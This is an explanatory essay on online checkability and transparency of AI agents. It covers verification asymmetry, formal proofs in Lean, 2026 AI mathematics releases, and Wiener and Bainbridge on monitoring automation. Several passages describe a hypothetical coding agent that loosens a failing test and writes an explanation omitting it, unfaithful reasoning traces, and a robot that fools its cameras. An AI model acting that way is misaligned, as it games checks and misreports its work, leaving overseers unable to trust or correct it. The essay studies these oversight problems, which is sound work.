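# Online checkability and transparency in AI systems

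## What online checkability asks for, and where the idea comes from

Online checkability requires that an AI system's operators, the people who give it its task, be able to check its proposals, actions and stated reasons while it is still working, early enough to change the outcome. Transparency, a companion requirement, means that what operators can see of the system's reasoning should match what produced its behaviour. The phrase "online checkability" comes from AI safety writing of the 2010s, when such systems were hypothetical. It now applies to ordinary office work because programmers and others hand long tasks to AI agents, which are built on language models and can run commands and edit files as well as write text.

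Suppose a company's billing system sometimes charges a customer twice, and a programmer asks a coding agent to fix it. The agent reads the code, runs the tests, edits several files and proposes a 400-line change. In a one-paragraph explanation above the change, the agent writes that the double charges came from a retry that fired before the first payment request had finished, that the new code puts a lock around the payment, and that all tests pass. The agent then waits for the programmer to approve the change or reject it.

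She can check three things. The first is the output, the 400 lines, which she can read, run, or attack by trying to provoke a double charge. The second is the explanation. She can check whether a retry could really cause this fault and whether the paragraph is right about where the lock is. The third is the process by which the agent arrived at these lines and this paragraph. The agent may have traced the fault to the retry. Or it may have tried one edit after another until the tests passed, loosened a test that kept failing, and afterwards written the paragraph as a plausible account of such a change.

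Passing one of these checks is little evidence of passing the others. If the lock stops the double charges but they had a different cause from the one the paragraph gives, the code is right and the paragraph is wrong. The code can also be dangerous even though every sentence in the paragraph is true, if the paragraph leaves out the loosened test. And even if the programmer is right to accept both, the process that produced them may still fail on the next task, which matters a lot if she plans to review the next forty changes less closely.

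### How a language model comes to give reasons

A language model works with tokens, which are pieces of text about the length of a word or less. According to a 2026 page from the University at Buffalo's computer science department, the model repeatedly predicts the most probable next token from patterns learned in training, the user's prompt and the text so far. It adds each new token to the text and uses the extended text to predict the next one. The model produces a reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, in the same way. It first writes intermediate text that works through the problem, then writes its answer with that text as part of its input.

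The trace can therefore affect the answer, since the answer depends on all the text before it. But the model computes each new token using a vast number of numerical weights, and none of that computation appears in the trace. Nothing in this process guarantees that the answer follows from the written steps, or that the steps include everything that influenced it. The paragraph above the 400-line change is the same kind of text, and the agent wrote it when it could already see the finished change.

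Reinforcement learning, or training on rewards, has a model attempt tasks many times and adjusts its weights to make the kinds of text that led to high scores more likely. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy argued, in a note that Willison (2025) reproduced, that this works best on tasks whose results a program can verify. When the score depends only on the result, such as whether the tests pass, training shapes the trace only through its effect on that result, and no part of the score rewards an accurate report.

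Operators can still use a trace while an agent works. Jankiewicz's *Questioning AI* includes the log of a coding session from June 2026, with the agent's written thoughts. At one point the agent writes about whether a small command-line program will be present on every machine, and whether one script could replace two. Jankiewicz interrupted on the basis of this plan, telling the agent that PHP was a poor language for such scripts and suggesting Python. The log is only an anecdote, and it doesn't show whether the text he read reflected what was driving the agent.

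### The Arbital list

The phrase "online checkability" appears in *Task-directed AGI*, a page on the reference site Arbital. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote much of the site's material on AI alignment. An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that can work on all kinds of problems, and the page is about one that carries out a series of human orders, each limited in scope. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called such a system a genie, in contrast to a sovereign, which pursues long-term goals on its own.

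The page's first reason why a genie might be easier to build safely is that it can be "online", meaning it can query its user before and during the task. It can do this only if an ambiguous situation arises and it recognizes the ambiguity. A coding agent that finds nothing unclear in "fix the double charges" won't ask whether it should also refund the old ones.

Further down, the page lists unsolved problems, including online checkability, transparency, "effable optimization" (roughly, a search for plans that people could follow in words), and explaining things to programmers without selecting whichever explanation best makes them feel that they understand. It does not define online checkability. Alignment Forum's *Task AGI*, another copy of the page, lacks the item about explaining and has one called "Do What I Mean", but it does not define online checkability either.

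The closest thing to a definition appears in the comments, where people dispute how much human involvement such an AI needs. One comment sketches an "online genie" that takes short-term objectives from people and carries them out conservatively. The genie describes its plans and their probable consequences, people check the descriptions, the genie acts, and people observe the results and make further requests. This sketch and the page's sense of "online" suggest a working definition of online checkability as operators' ability to check an AI's proposals, actions and reasons while it works, early enough to intervene.

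Under this definition, checking something takes more than seeing it. The programmer can see the change when she has 400 lines on her screen and ten minutes before a meeting, but she can check it only if that is enough time for her to tell a good change from a bad one. How early the check must happen depends on the action. She can reverse a change to the code the next morning, but by then the charges that a faulty version made overnight have already reached people's bank accounts.

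Online checkability also depends on what happens when someone stops the AI. In *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, Yudkowsky (2016) wanted an abort button that leaves the world in a safe state. If the AI is halfway through building nanomachines, the button has to switch them off too. A similar problem arises when a programmer stops a database conversion after half the customer records have been rewritten. Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to check with its user before developing new technology or acquiring new resources. For a coding agent, that might mean asking before it uses an unfamiliar software library or the password to the live payment system.

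Some current software has pauses of this kind built in. Willison (2026) describes tools that stop mid-task to ask the user a question, in release notes for an agent that works with his database tool Datasette. The agent's turn stays suspended until the user answers, even if the server restarts, and the tool then runs again from the top with the stored answer filled in. Willison therefore tells developers to put the question before any side effects, because the tool will repeat anything it did before asking. Saving a database query that the agent has written always requires human approval, and the agent shows the full query first. These pauses give the user time to check a query, but not the ability to tell whether it is sound or harmful.

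### Verifying a plan by asking about it

A companion page, Arbital's *Safe plan identification and verification*, is more specific about what a successful check would achieve. It poses the problem of giving a task-directed AI examples, instructions and answers to its queries so that (a) the AI can identify outcomes in which the task is done, (b) it can generate an acceptable plan for reaching one of them without bad side effects, and (c) the user can verify through further questions that the plan is acceptable. The page distinguishes this from the whole problem of building such an AI, which also includes, for instance, making it accept correction.

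Clause (c) distinguishes a plan that is safe from one that the user knows to be safe. An agent could satisfy (a) and (b) with a flawless fix for the billing fault, and the programmer would still be guessing when she pressed "approve". The clause also lets her verify the plan by asking questions, such as what happens if two payment requests arrive in the same instant, or which tests the agent altered. But each reply comes from the system whose plan is in doubt, a difficulty the page does not discuss. Her questions help most when she can check the reply against something the agent did not write. The version history will show her which tests changed, but she has no independent record of why the agent changed them.

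An outcome can easily look acceptable without being so. In a comment on the open-problems page, the AI researcher Paul Christiano gave an example from a conversation with the roboticist Chelsea Finn. Finn's group had trained a robot to recognise success at a task, which Christiano thought was putting a block into a slot, and then to produce what it would recognise as success. The robot held the block where it looked to the cameras as if it were in the slot, though it was far away. As Christiano remembered it, the group fixed the problem by adding the positions of the robot's joints, which gave a second source of information about whether the block was in the slot. The story is second-hand, but human checkers also do better with two independent views of a result than with one.

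More ways for clause (c) to fail appear in LessWrong's *User querying*, a list of what can go wrong when an AI checks possibly bad actions with its user:

- The user may be unable to tell which of the flagged items are actually bad.
- There may be too many of them. In the page's example the user has time for 1,000 items, and one time in ten a truly bad item is not among them.
- An AI that learns to avoid whatever its user has rejected may move towards harmful options that the user fails to recognise as harmful.
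- The reason for the flag may be beyond the user. The example is AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, trying to explain to a person why a move is bad.

According to the page, the user in the last case has to trust the AI blindly, so the query serves no purpose and it would be simpler to tell the AI to avoid possibly bad actions altogether. These arguments are theoretical, concern systems that nobody had built, and don't show how often each failure would occur. They do establish that an AI can ask permission at every step and still fall short of clause (c).

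Mainstream computer science researchers have since taken up the question. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Microsoft and the Allen Institute for AI, includes among its open challenges how an agent should help a person verify its behaviour and how it should choose the right level of detail. The billing change has both problems. One paragraph doesn't give a reader enough to verify 400 lines, and a commentary on every line might take longer to read than the code.

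### Earlier statements of the problem

Four years before the open-problems page, Yudkowsky had debated much the same question with Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) criticised the organisation that later became MIRI for neglecting the difference between a tool and an agent. Both calculate which action would do best on some measure. An agent then takes that action, while a tool summarises the calculation for a person, including the likely intermediate outcomes and the other actions that scored well. Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which displays a route but doesn't drive the car. He expected a general AI working as a tool to let people see its reasoning, and he saw no reason to fear that it would deliberately mislead them.

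Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, from the same year, treats the summary as a hard problem in its own right. The chess computer Deep Blue's true reason for recommending a pawn move is a search tree of billions of possible move sequences. If a planning AI explained why a certain DNA sequence would yield a protein that cures cancer, people could not verify for themselves even that the protein would fold as predicted. A laboratory could make the protein and test it, which would be a slow but sound check on the output, but the reasons would remain obscure.

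Karnofsky's scheme guarantees a useful pause before anything happens. Its guarantee of transparency is weaker, because it depends on programmers being able to separate the calculating from the reporting. They cannot do this cleanly in a language model, because the reasoning trace is part of the calculation and the same loop produces the closing explanation.

MIRI's *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, a post of August 2013, sets out what it presents as a common view, from an engineering perspective. Testing a system as a black box, by its inputs and outputs alone, gives some confidence that it will behave as intended, but a system that people can inspect allows further methods of verification. The most capable methods tend to be the least open to inspection. A neural network stores what it has learned in numerical weights, from which a developer can tell very little about why it gave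 a certain result. A logic-based system holds its knowledge in explicit statements, and engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that such a system meets its specification, though the proof covers only the conditions that the specifier thought of.

The post quotes a 2000 book by John Fox and Subrata Das for the question behind online checkability. The book says designers should ask of their systems not only "do they work?" but also "do they work for good reasons?" The programmer's tests address the first question, and she can use the agent's paragraph to address the second.

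MIRI raised open questions about the common view. One that closely fits the billing case is what happens to transparency as a system grows. A system of 200 logical rules may be easy to inspect, but one of 100,000 may not be. In the billing case, the code is very explicit and all 400 lines are open to view, yet a reviewer can still miss the line that matters. MIRI also asked how much of a system's transparency comes from the system itself and how much from the interface people use to inspect it.

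Language models are hard to place on the post's scale from opaque to transparent. They are neural networks, which puts them at the opaque end, but they also produce fluent reasons in plain English. A person reading a logic-based system sees the same statements that the program uses, whereas a language model's stated reasons can differ from what produced its behaviour. Transparency in a language model therefore also requires that the two match.

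Researchers now study several properties that the early writing left bundled together. For the billing change, four of them come down to these questions:

| Property | Question about the 400-line change |
|---|---|
| Checkability | With her skill, her time and the test suite, can the programmer tell whether the change is correct? |
| Faithfulness | Does the paragraph report the factors that caused the agent to write these lines? |
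| Legibility | Can the programmer follow the paragraph, and find an error in it if there is one? |
| Monitorability | Could a person or program reading the agent's trace and actions predict that it had loosened a test? |

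## Checkability: when an answer is easier to verify than to find

Whether the 400-line billing change is checkable depends on who is checking it. A colleague who wrote the payment system might spot a misplaced lock in a minute, while a new hire might miss it after a full day. Checkability is therefore a property of both the answer and the verifier. The verifier is the person or program that decides whether to accept the answer, with a given amount of skill, time and equipment.

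A verifier's completeness is the share of right answers it accepts. A sound verifier rejects wrong answers, and its soundness error is the share of them it accepts. Each check also takes time, money and expertise. A manager who approves every change uses almost none of these and has perfect completeness, but no soundness. Rejecting every change would be perfectly sound but would stop all work.

How much an approval is worth also depends on how often the agent is right. Write p for the share of its changes that are right, c for the verifier's completeness and s for the soundness error. Among the changes that the verifier accepts, the share that are right is

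pc / (pc + (1 − p)s).

Suppose the programmer approves 95% of good changes and 20% of bad ones. If 80% of the agent's changes are good, then 95% of what she approves is good. If only half of them are good, the figure falls to about 83%, even though she reviews as well as before.

The formula assumes that bad changes are unrelated to what she tends to miss. An agent that keeps revising until something passes breaks that assumption. If each bad version has an independent 20% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of ten gets through is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. For this reason, computer scientists usually require soundness against the most misleading wrong answer anyone could submit, not just a typical one, and few human code reviewers would meet that standard.

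### Certificates and the class NP

Arithmetic has checks that do well on all three counts. Someone looking for two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8051 could try dividing by the primes in order (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on), but would make 22 failed divisions before reaching 83. Checking the answer 83 × 97 takes one multiplication. A pair is right if its product is 8051 and wrong otherwise. The check is the same however the pair was found, even if someone noticed that 8051 is 90² − 7² and got 83 and 97 without searching.

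The gap between checking factors and finding them widens as the numbers grow. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives the example of the product of two 1,000-digit primes. Verifying a proposed pair of factors takes a split second, but finding them is practically impossible. Cook applies this to generative AI, whose unreliability matters less when checking an answer takes far less effort than producing it.

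The answer to "Does 8051 have a divisor between 2 and 90?" is "yes", and the factor 83 is a certificate, which is evidence that makes a quick check possible. Problems like this belong to NP, the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the problem. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve quickly without being given a certificate. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, which would mean that some answers are easy to check but hard to find.

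The size of the gap between finding an answer and checking it is still partly conjecture. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis that OpenAI announced in October 2026. The hypothesis sets a conjectured limit on how fast any algorithm can solve one standard NP problem. If the disproof holds up, that problem can be solved faster than researchers had assumed, though finding a solution could still take far longer than checking one.

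Problems in NP are guaranteed to have short certificates only for "yes" answers, which matters for reviewing software. The certificate for a bug is an input that makes the program fail. If someone claims that two simultaneous payment requests still produce a double charge, the programmer can send two such requests and check for one. A claim that there is no bug usually has no short certificate, because passing tests cover only the inputs that somebody thought to test.

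In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the AI alignment researcher Jan Leike argues that people are poor at finding subtle bugs in a large codebase, but that if a second language model points to a possible bug, judging whether it is real is much easier than finding it. He's right about the bugs that the model points to, but those that neither the model nor the person notices remain. A later section discusses how far such models can solve this problem.

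### The argument from easy verification

Leike generalises from the example to a principle, that evaluation is easier than generation. Much of the hope for overseeing very capable AI rests on this principle, since it would let people supervise work that they could not have done themselves. Spelled out, the argument needs four premises:

1. For many tasks, checking an answer is easier than producing one.
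2. The tasks that people give to AI are among them.
3. The operator has the skill and time to do the checking.
4. What the operator checks is what the operator wants.

Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives the examples of sudoku and crossword puzzles, which take a long time to solve and almost no time to check. He also points out that a team of engineers needs years to write the code behind a site like Instagram, whereas people can quickly see whether the site works. Unlike the puzzles, the website is only partly easy to check, because a visitor can see that photographs load but not whether the company stores passwords safely.

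John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, objected that such examples are preselected. People who say that verification is easier than generation are often thinking of problems in NP, which is by definition the class of problems whose answers are easy to verify. For other problems, verification can be harder than generation. Anyone can write a program that halts, such as a single line that prints a word, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine for every program whether it halts.

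Several people replied that this compares the wrong things. A verifier only has to check the program that somebody has submitted, not every possible program. The example would threaten oversight only if some particular program were easier to write than to check, and the one-line program is easy to write and easy to check. A verifier can also ask for a different program when she can't tell whether the submitted one will halt, as with a program that searches for a contradiction in arithmetic and halts only if it finds one. This makes the check less complete, because the verifier will reject some programs that do halt, but it preserves soundness. Similarly, the billing programmer can refuse the 400 lines and ask for forty that she can follow.

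Sending work back helps only if somebody can produce a version that is both good and checkable. That may not be possible in another example from the same debate, where a person outsources part of an app and gets back a large piece of C code that may have security holes. She could use formal verification, proving mathematically that the code meets a specification, but writing down precisely what she wants may take as much work as writing the code. The contractor also has an advantage over her, because they can stick to techniques they understand well, while she has to review whatever techniques they chose. Rules about style, size and permitted libraries can reduce that advantage by limiting the contractor's choices.

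Participants in the debate also distinguished the claim that verification is easier than generation from the claim that verification is easy. Someone buying a refrigerator can't detect most of its hidden design flaws, yet finding them would probably still be less work than designing a better refrigerator. For an operator, the absolute difficulty matters more. If the billing change takes a day to write and an hour to review, a programmer with ten minutes still can't finish the review.

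Wentworth's objection refutes the claim that verification is easier in general. Verification may still be easier for a great many particular tasks, and the replies give good reasons to believe that it is. The case for oversight therefore depends on which tasks people actually delegate.

### Memos, security reviews and research directions

Suppose the billing company asks an AI for a strategy memo, and the memo recommends expanding into Brazil. A reader can check the market figures and the arithmetic in the budget, but she has no procedure she could run this week to tell good recommendations from bad ones. The memo may also leave out something important, such as a local competitor, and checking each sentence might not reveal the omission.

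In a security review, it is easier to verify that a reported hole exists than that the rest of the system is safe. If the AI reports a hole in the login page and supplies an attack that exploits it, an engineer can run the attack on a test copy of the system. Properly checking the claim that no other attack exists means doing the review again. If the AI reports five real holes and omits a sixth, checking the five will not reveal the omission.

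Research directions are even harder to check. Suppose an AI recommends that a laboratory spend three years on a battery material. The laboratory can confirm that the cited papers exist, that it can afford the equipment, and perhaps that a first experiment gives the predicted result. But judging whether the direction is fruitful requires work that nobody has done yet, and researchers may disagree about what counts as fruitful.

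These tasks call for judgement, so the operator's skill matters more than it does in factoring. Inexperienced reviewers have trouble knowing which questions to ask. A programmer who has never worked on payments may not think to ask what happens when the bank's reply arrives after the system has stopped waiting. She can check everything she thinks of, find no problems and feel as confident as an expert would. A certificate lowers the skill needed. A person can check 83 × 97 by multiplying, without knowing any methods of factoring.

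A sound check may still test for the wrong thing. Multiplying 83 by 97 shows that they are factors of 8051. If the question asked for prime factors, the verifier must also show that both are prime, here by checking that neither is divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7. In the billing case, the programmer wants customers to be charged correctly, but she can easily check only that the tests pass.

Ergonomics was an everyday example in the Wentworth debate. A keyboard can work perfectly in the shop and still hurt its owner's wrists months later. Those who pressed the objection expected the same problem with AI. They argued that people will be able to delegate work whose properties are easy to verify, but that some properties that matter are not. Their critics answered that the existence of hard-to-verify properties doesn't make generation as easy as verification in general. Both points can be true, and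 together they weaken the fourth premise for open-ended work. Training can weaken it further, because a system rewarded for passing a check gets better at passing it, including in cases where it can pass without doing what the operator wanted.

### Answers that only time can check

Some answers are easy to check, but only after people have relied on them. If an AI forecasts in January that a bill will become law by June, anyone can easily check this in July. Forecasts stated as probabilities take longer to check. If the AI gives the bill a 70% chance and the bill fails, that is only weak evidence of a bad forecast. If it gives 70% to each of 100 unrelated events and only 50 of them happen, its forecasting is clearly flawed, but the operator learns this only after acting on many of the forecasts.

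Software has the same problem, because some faults show up only in production, when real customers use the program. The billing fix might pass every test and then charge people twice on the busiest shopping day of the year, when thousands of requests arrive together. The customers' bank statements would then serve as a certificate that the fix was wrong.

A check that arrives after the system has acted can't stop that action, so it doesn't provide online checkability. Operators can still use the result to decide how far to trust the system next time, and developers can use it as a reward in training. Operators can sometimes get part of the evidence earlier. The company could replay last month's payment requests through the new code, or release the fix to 1% of its customers. Such trials mostly catch common faults. If the company handles 100,000 payments a day and the fault affects one payment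 in 100,000, it will appear in a 1% release about once every 100 days.

The company may never be able to check the strategy memo conclusively. If it expands into Brazil and loses money, it still won't know how it would have done without expanding, or whether the advice was sound and the company was unlucky.

### Formal proof and the statement it proves

Mathematical proof is the best case for online checking, because a proof can be checked before anyone relies on it, and software can now do much of the checking. In Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, people or AI systems write definitions, theorems and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check every step. A comparatively small program at its core, called the kernel, accepts a proof only if each step follows by fixed logical rules from the axioms and results already proved, regardless of how the proof was found.

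A Lean proof is a certificate for a theorem, and the kernel is a verifier with very low soundness error. The kernel could have bugs, but people can guard against them by also running checkers written by other programmers. Completeness is more limited, because Lean can't check a correct argument on paper until someone has formalized it, or translated it into Lean.

Verifiers also have to rule out two shortcuts, both of which software detects easily. An author can leave a gap in a Lean proof by writing the keyword "sorry", or add new axioms, which might assume the desired result.

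It is harder to make sure that the formal statement means what its author intended. In Lean's ordinary arithmetic of natural numbers, 3 − 5 and division by zero both give 0, so a familiar-looking formula can have an unfamiliar meaning. Suppose the billing company obtained a formal proof that its system makes at most one charge for each payment number. If a retry creates a new payment number, the customer still pays twice, even though the theorem is true and the kernel correctly accepts the proof. Only someone who knows what the company wanted can see that it proved the wrong theorem, and they have to read both the statement and the definitions it uses.

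### OpenAI's mathematical proofs

A run of AI-generated proofs in 2026 tested these ideas on a large scale. In August, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, with a Lean certificate for each result. At the company's rates, the text its model generated while finding all ten would have cost roughly $2,000. Experts then told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. Lean can't detect this because citations don't affect whether a proof is correct.

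On 8 September OpenAI announced a much larger result in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow could break down, its speed becoming infinite in a finite time. An internal OpenAI system produced a written proof that it can, along with a Lean version. According to Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?*, around 10,000 AI agents worked on the equations at the same time and reached the proof after 88 hours. Formalizing and verifying it took another 17 hours.

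Human review has been slower. Two weeks after the announcement, mathematicians interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the 166-page manuscript was technically correct but had learned little from it. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reports that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, called the problem "apparently" solved and said the proof still needed review.

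In October, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) showed in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that the Lean proof differs from the written proof. One estimate in the written proof bounds a function using four more derivatives of the input than of the output, while the closest Lean result needs five, so it is weaker. For a bound on the fluid's pressure, the Lean code proves a different inequality by a different argument. When the mathematicians asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to look for discrepancies in the first passage, it found the extra derivative in under four minutes.

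They also used a small example to show how such a mismatch can hide a mistake. The polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 equals (x − 1)²(x + 1), so it is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave the chatbot a false proof of this, which factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked it to write that argument in Lean. The chatbot returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factorization, so the theorem had a good certificate even though the written proof was wrong.

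Bastounis and his co-authors do not claim that OpenAI's written proof is mistaken. Anders Hansen, one of the three, thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times. The mismatch therefore gives little reason to doubt the theorem, but anyone who wants to reuse a step from the 166 pages can't assume that Lean has checked it. The three mathematicians also prove that faithfully translating mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem. As with Wentworth's example, that result concerns all possible texts, so people can still compare two particular ones, as the three mathematicians did.

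#### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant.

Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports, based on the company's repository, that about 42% of the main results had a Lean formalization, or about 156 of 372 if each family has one main result. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports a company representative's statement that about half of the results went out without full verification. The two figures may measure different things, but by either one, a large share of the release has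 no machine-checked certificate. OpenAI warned that some of the unformalized results might have problems.

OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Accounts differ on who found it. Fakti.bg reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit did, whereas Infobae credits outside experts. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts to correct proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

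Seventeen of the 722 manuscripts, a little over 2%, have been withdrawn or revised, but this figure counts only problems found early and is not an error rate. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae reports that he is concerned about the majority that have no Lean verification.

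People have been slow to confirm proofs that are hard to read. One of OpenAI's October proofs settles a special case of the Hodge conjecture, another famous open problem. It had still not been verified in late November, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times report. The number theorist Dongryul Kim said that the result had simplified his own work but that he didn't know whether anyone understood the proof.

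Close reading can also raise the value of a result. Fraza's *Штучний інтелект OpenAI несподівано розв'язав складну математичну задачу* relays a December New Scientist report that outside researchers had found that a proof OpenAI had already published contained the solution to a harder problem than the one set. The problem concerns the minimum size of the logic circuits needed for a computation. This account is second-hand, but it fits formal checking, where software can confirm that a theorem is true and people still have to work out what it implies.

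OpenAI consulted an independent group of mathematicians before releasing 722 AI-generated mathematical manuscripts, and the group recommended formal proofs wherever possible. The group did not endorse the results, and it asked laboratories to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models that other scientists can't use, according to Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026).

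Outsiders cannot check a proof that a company withholds. On 26 October OpenAI said that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a framework that underlies much of particle physics. Hindustan Times reports that the 1,147-page proof stayed private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it.

#### Seventeen million lines in a day

The clearest success for formal checking came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeros of a function that encodes the distribution of the prime numbers. Alpöge published a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean code. Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that Alpöge did not publish a conventional paper.

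A day later the people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, declared the proof correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out four checks:

- Experts in Lean and number theory had carefully vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which was part of Mathlib.
- Dozens of people compiled the 17 million lines without errors and obtained the same exported proof.
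- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved is exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Several proof checkers, including Lean's own kernel and others in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof.

Alpöge's search for a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis lasted from 6 October to 16 November. One checker accepted the proof in about 3 minutes and another in about 28, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the checkers worked on an inert export of the proof, so that any malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere with them. Sutherland, who ran his own verification, found that the proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms.

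To reach this verdict, people had to understand one short statement and the definitions it depends on, but they didn't have to read 17 million lines. They also had help from experts who had already examined the statement and definitions. The billing company has no such statement of what it means to charge customers correctly, so someone would have to write one and someone else would have to check it.

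Alpöge acknowledged that the proof uses methods from outside his field that he doesn't fully understand, and he planned to make it readable for people. On 22 November the Clay Institute's website still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved. Its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians before it considers awarding the prize, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

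## Checking at the speed at which the system works

People can check an agent's work before it acts, while it acts, or afterwards, and only the first two count as online checks. If the programmer reads the billing change before it goes live, she can prevent every double charge it would have caused. If she watches the agent convert 100,000 customer records and sees at record 5,000 that the amounts are wrong, she can stop it before it converts the other 95,000. If she learns of the fault from next month's bank statements, she can only refund the customers and withdraw the change.

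The same check can come after one action and before another. A code review, for example, happens after the agent writes the code and before customers use it. Writing code on a test copy of the system harms nobody, so the programmer loses little by leaving the agent alone until it finishes. An operator can let the agent run freely between checks as long as each check comes before the harm it should prevent.

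A check during a task prevents harm only if someone can notice a problem, judge it and stop the agent before the harm occurs. Suppose the agent takes an action every two seconds and the programmer needs 30 seconds to judge one. After ten minutes the agent has taken 300 actions and she has judged 20, so the next action she looks at is already more than nine minutes old. If the agent waits for her approval each time, she reviews every action before it happens, but the 300 actions take at least two and a half hours. People were arguing about whether to accept late checks or slow machines long before language models existed.

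### Wiener and Bainbridge on faster machines

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) granted that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they build. But understanding it may take them longer than the machine takes to finish its work, perhaps years or generations longer, so their criticism may be ineffective "until long after it is relevant". He compared them to a driver whose car hits a wall before the driver can react to what he sees.

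Wiener pointed to programs that learned to play checkers and could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. Losing at checkers is harmless, but he thought militaries might use learning machines to control weapons. They would have to train these machines on war games, and a machine could then win on points under rules that didn't match what the country wanted.

Wiener also distinguished the power to stop a machine from the knowledge of when to stop it. A patient with ataxia may have healthy muscles and still be unable to stand, because he can't sense what position his body is in. The owner of a bottle factory running at maximum output can halt production any day, but he may go bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have. An abort button like the one Yudkowsky wanted would not help an operator who doesn't know that anything is wrong. Wiener concluded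 that people who can't intervene in time had better be sure beforehand that the purpose they put into the machine is the one they really want.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is about the people who supervise automated industrial plants and aircraft. Automation leaves these operators with two jobs, watching for faults and taking over when one occurs, and Bainbridge argued that it makes them worse at both.

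One reason is that, according to studies of vigilance, even a highly motivated person can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Managers can make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are, and pressing "approve" takes even less thought.

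The computer's speed and skill are a bigger obstacle to checking. If engineers can fully specify a decision, a computer can make it faster than a person can, taking more factors into account and applying the criteria more exactly. An operator therefore can't check in real time that the computer is following its rules. He can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. But if the plant uses a computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, his own judgement is a poor standard, which is why Bainbridge called monitoring the computer "an impossible task".

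Taking over is difficult because the operator has lost track of the process. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a plant by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what it was doing. An operator called in by an alarm has no such preparation. A programmer who interrupts an agent two hours into a task likewise has to work out what it has done before she can tell whether its next step is wrong.

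Bainbridge's argument is about checking decisions one at a time as the machine makes them. It doesn't apply to a result that comes with a certificate, such as the factors of 8051, which anyone can check without following the search for them. Her computers also followed rules that engineers had written down, so it was clear what counted as a correct decision. A coding agent has no such rules, so it's harder to say what its operator should check for. But the operator can take as long as necessary to check code on a test copy, which isn't possible with a chemical reaction in progress.

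She drew practical rules from this. If a process can safely run for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening, a person can handle the fault. If it can fail within seconds, the response has to be automatic, and if no reliable automatic response exists and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. If people must monitor the details of a computer's decisions, the computer has to work by methods and at a pace they can follow, even where that is less efficient. Human checking can also do more harm than good. She cited a 1980 study in which a system performed worse with computer assistance because the operator still made the decisions and checking the computer added to the workload.

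### Asking the operator or predicting the answer

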